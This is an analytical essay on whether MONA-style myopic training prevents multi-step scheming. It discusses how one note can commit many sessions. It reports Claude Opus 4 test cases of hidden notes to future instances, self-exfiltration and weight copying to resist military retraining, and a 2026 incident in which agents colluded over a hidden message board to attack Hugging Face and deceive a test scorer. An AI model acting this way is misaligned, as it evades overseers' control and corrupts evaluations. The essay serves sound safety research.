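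Ngo's fourth premise is meant to rule out the possibility that an overseer could predict roughly how a plan will turn out without imagining it vividly enough to be deceived by it. To reward an agent for making a particular bolt months before a rocket needs it, the overseer has to foresee the design in detail, and Ngo thinks engineering generally depends on finer details than persuasion does. This premise seems weaker when the agent can explain its plan, because an engineer can check a drawing that shows where the bolt goes without predicting everything else the agent will write.

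Ngo also doubted that reward is the main reason an agent would tamper with its own training. An agent is unlikely to discover how to do this by chance, so it would have to intend it first, and developers should worry about that intention. MONA's experiments count partly against this view. Under ordinary RL, agents learned to block a camera and to write trivial tests simply because doing so earned reward. But neither agent interfered with the software that trained it, which would be much harder to do by accident.

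### Could training lead to such a policy?

Shah agreed with Ngo that one-step training need not produce an agent that thinks only one step ahead, but he did not consider such short-sightedness the main benefit of the training. He argued that small errors in a reward can encourage catastrophic behaviour, while small errors in approval probably do not. For example, if an agent starts to seize power to collect more berries, the overseer sees this and disapproves. Ngo replied that an overseer who can notice the power-seeking could just as well penalise it with an ordinary reward.

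Filan raised the example of the novel with Lindner in their interview. Lindner accepted that a policy of long-term manipulation might be optimal under one-step training, but thought that training was much less likely to lead to such a policy. Training changes a model gradually, in whatever direction scores better at the time. According to Lindner, Ngo's argument starts with a model that already makes long-term plans against its overseers.

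Filan responded with a story in which each small change scores better. An AI that makes chemicals happens to produce one that leaves people slightly woozy and content. The overseer imagines taking it, predicts they would then rate it highly, and so gives it a good rating now. Training then favours chemicals with a slightly stronger effect, and so on. Lindner had no argument against the story but said the question was how often a locally good action would also happen to prepare a hack.

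Lindner's reply is a good reason to doubt that MONA would create a manipulative agent from scratch. It helps less if pretraining or earlier training has already produced one, because MONA might then fail to remove the manipulation. In the earlier policy-gradient example, the push against rigged notes is about 25 times weaker for an agent that rigs 1% of its notes than for one that rigs half of them.

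### One note can commit many sessions

In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues concede that an agent might reason about its goals and how it works, then pick a single action that commits its future selves to whatever best serves those goals. Reinforcement learning would give it no incentive to do this, but training might favour, for other reasons, the kind of agent that thinks this is a great idea. They consider this a reasonable concern but not an inevitable outcome. They also think that variants of reinforcement learning give developers finer control over how an agent relates to its future selves than anyone has over how people relate to theirs.

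A lasting note makes such a commitment easier, because only one session has to think of the plan. Suppose a plan requires five sessions in a row to cooperate, and each session has a 1% chance of coming up with the plan by itself. Without notes or other traces of the plan, and if the sessions are independent, the chance that all five cooperate is

$$0.01^5=10^{-10}$$

If the first session can write the plan down, and each later session has a 90% chance of following it, the chance becomes

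$$0.01\times0.9^4\approx0.0066$$

or about 1 in 150. The real difference would be smaller, since sessions with the same weights in similar circumstances tend to have similar ideas. But the note also remains available if the next session ignores it, so a later one can still take up the plan.

Some evidence supports the assumption that a model continues plans far more readily than it starts them. In Anthropic's fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 rarely started trying to copy itself out of the company's control. When it was told that such an attempt had already succeeded, and a file documented its earlier progress, it generally carried on. In one example, it read the file and followed the instructions without asking whether it should continue.

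Anthropic attributes this mainly to excessive deference towards the user, who in these scenarios was supposedly an earlier instance of the model. The later session can therefore act on the note without sharing the goal of the session that wrote it, as long as it treats the note as an instruction. Anthropic found that its ordinary training had not substantially penalised this behaviour, and it added targeted measures only very late, so the released model still largely had this tendency.

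MONA could help at this point because the session that continues the plan is a step that gets its own approval score. An overseer who sees the agent following a harmful note can score that step low without waiting for the result. But this changes the agent's behaviour only if training includes such notes. A developer would have to plant them, since an agent that rarely starts harmful plans will rarely leave such notes itself.

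### Hidden notes in tests of Claude Opus 4

Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 for Anthropic and found that it sometimes left hidden notes to future instances of itself, trying to undermine its developers' intentions. Apollo judged that these attempts would probably not have worked, but still advised against releasing that version, which strategically deceived people more than any other leading model Apollo had studied.

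The tests put strong pressure on the model. Most of the prompts asked it to pursue some goal "at any cost", and none resembled the usual prompt for a helpful assistant. The early version was also far too willing to follow harmful instructions. While investigating this, the developers found that they had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning data with harmful system prompts. Anthropic did not have results from these tests for the final version, but judged from similar scenarios that it behaved roughly like other released models.

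In one of Anthropic's own tests, the model found evidence, invented for the test, that its developers were about to retrain it for military work. It sent a copy of its weights to an outside group and openly recorded its reasons in a file for future instances. The file contained no instructions, but a later instance that read it could have taken it as a precedent. Anthropic saw behaviour like this in only a few extreme scenarios.

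The model's developers pretrained it on a large body of text, then trained it using human feedback, written principles and selected character traits. They also reviewed its behaviour during reinforcement learning. None of this tests MONA, because no otherwise identical model was trained one step at a time. In Apollo's tests, the prompt also usually supplied the goal. The results show that a model can think of using notes to influence its successors, but not that it would do so for a goal of its own, or that long-horizon training taught it to.

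### A message board that outlasted its authors

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had no such instruction to coordinate. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and some found a way to leave messages where others could read them. According to METR, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13, and about 700 joined the attack. They attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it.

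The board worked as a shared memory, and plans on it could pass from one agent to the next. About ten hours after one agent set up the board, a second agent with the same task arrived and received a dossier of the first agent's unfinished research. The second agent succeeded the first and began to direct others, who often divided their assignments further. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work traceable to the second agent.

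Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would give the group information. This resembles writing a rigged note, except that the benefit could go to another agent. If each agent's run is a separate episode with its own reward, ordinary RL gives an agent no more credit than MONA does for helping an agent in another run. In that case, the behaviour could have come from the agents' earlier habits or from what they read on the board. It could also have been partly self-interested, because some of the agents that took these risks believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, and a general method of cheating might have rescued their own scores.

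METR's investigation covered the agents' behavior during the test but not earlier incidents from training. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model that OpenAI described as highly persistent. The evidence doesn't isolate the effect of the optimization horizon. MONA might have prevented some of this behavior if long-horizon reinforcement learning taught the agents to persist with such schemes, but it might have made little difference if they acquired the tendency in pretraining or generalized it from ordinary teamwork.

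An experiment could distinguish these explanations by giving two copies of the same model a goal that takes several sessions to achieve. One copy would train with ordinary RL and the other with MONA, on the same unrelated tasks and with the same overseer. Each would then receive an empty notes file and a chance to pursue the original goal. If both still left notes to further that goal equally often, MONA would have failed to remove a plan it never rewarded.
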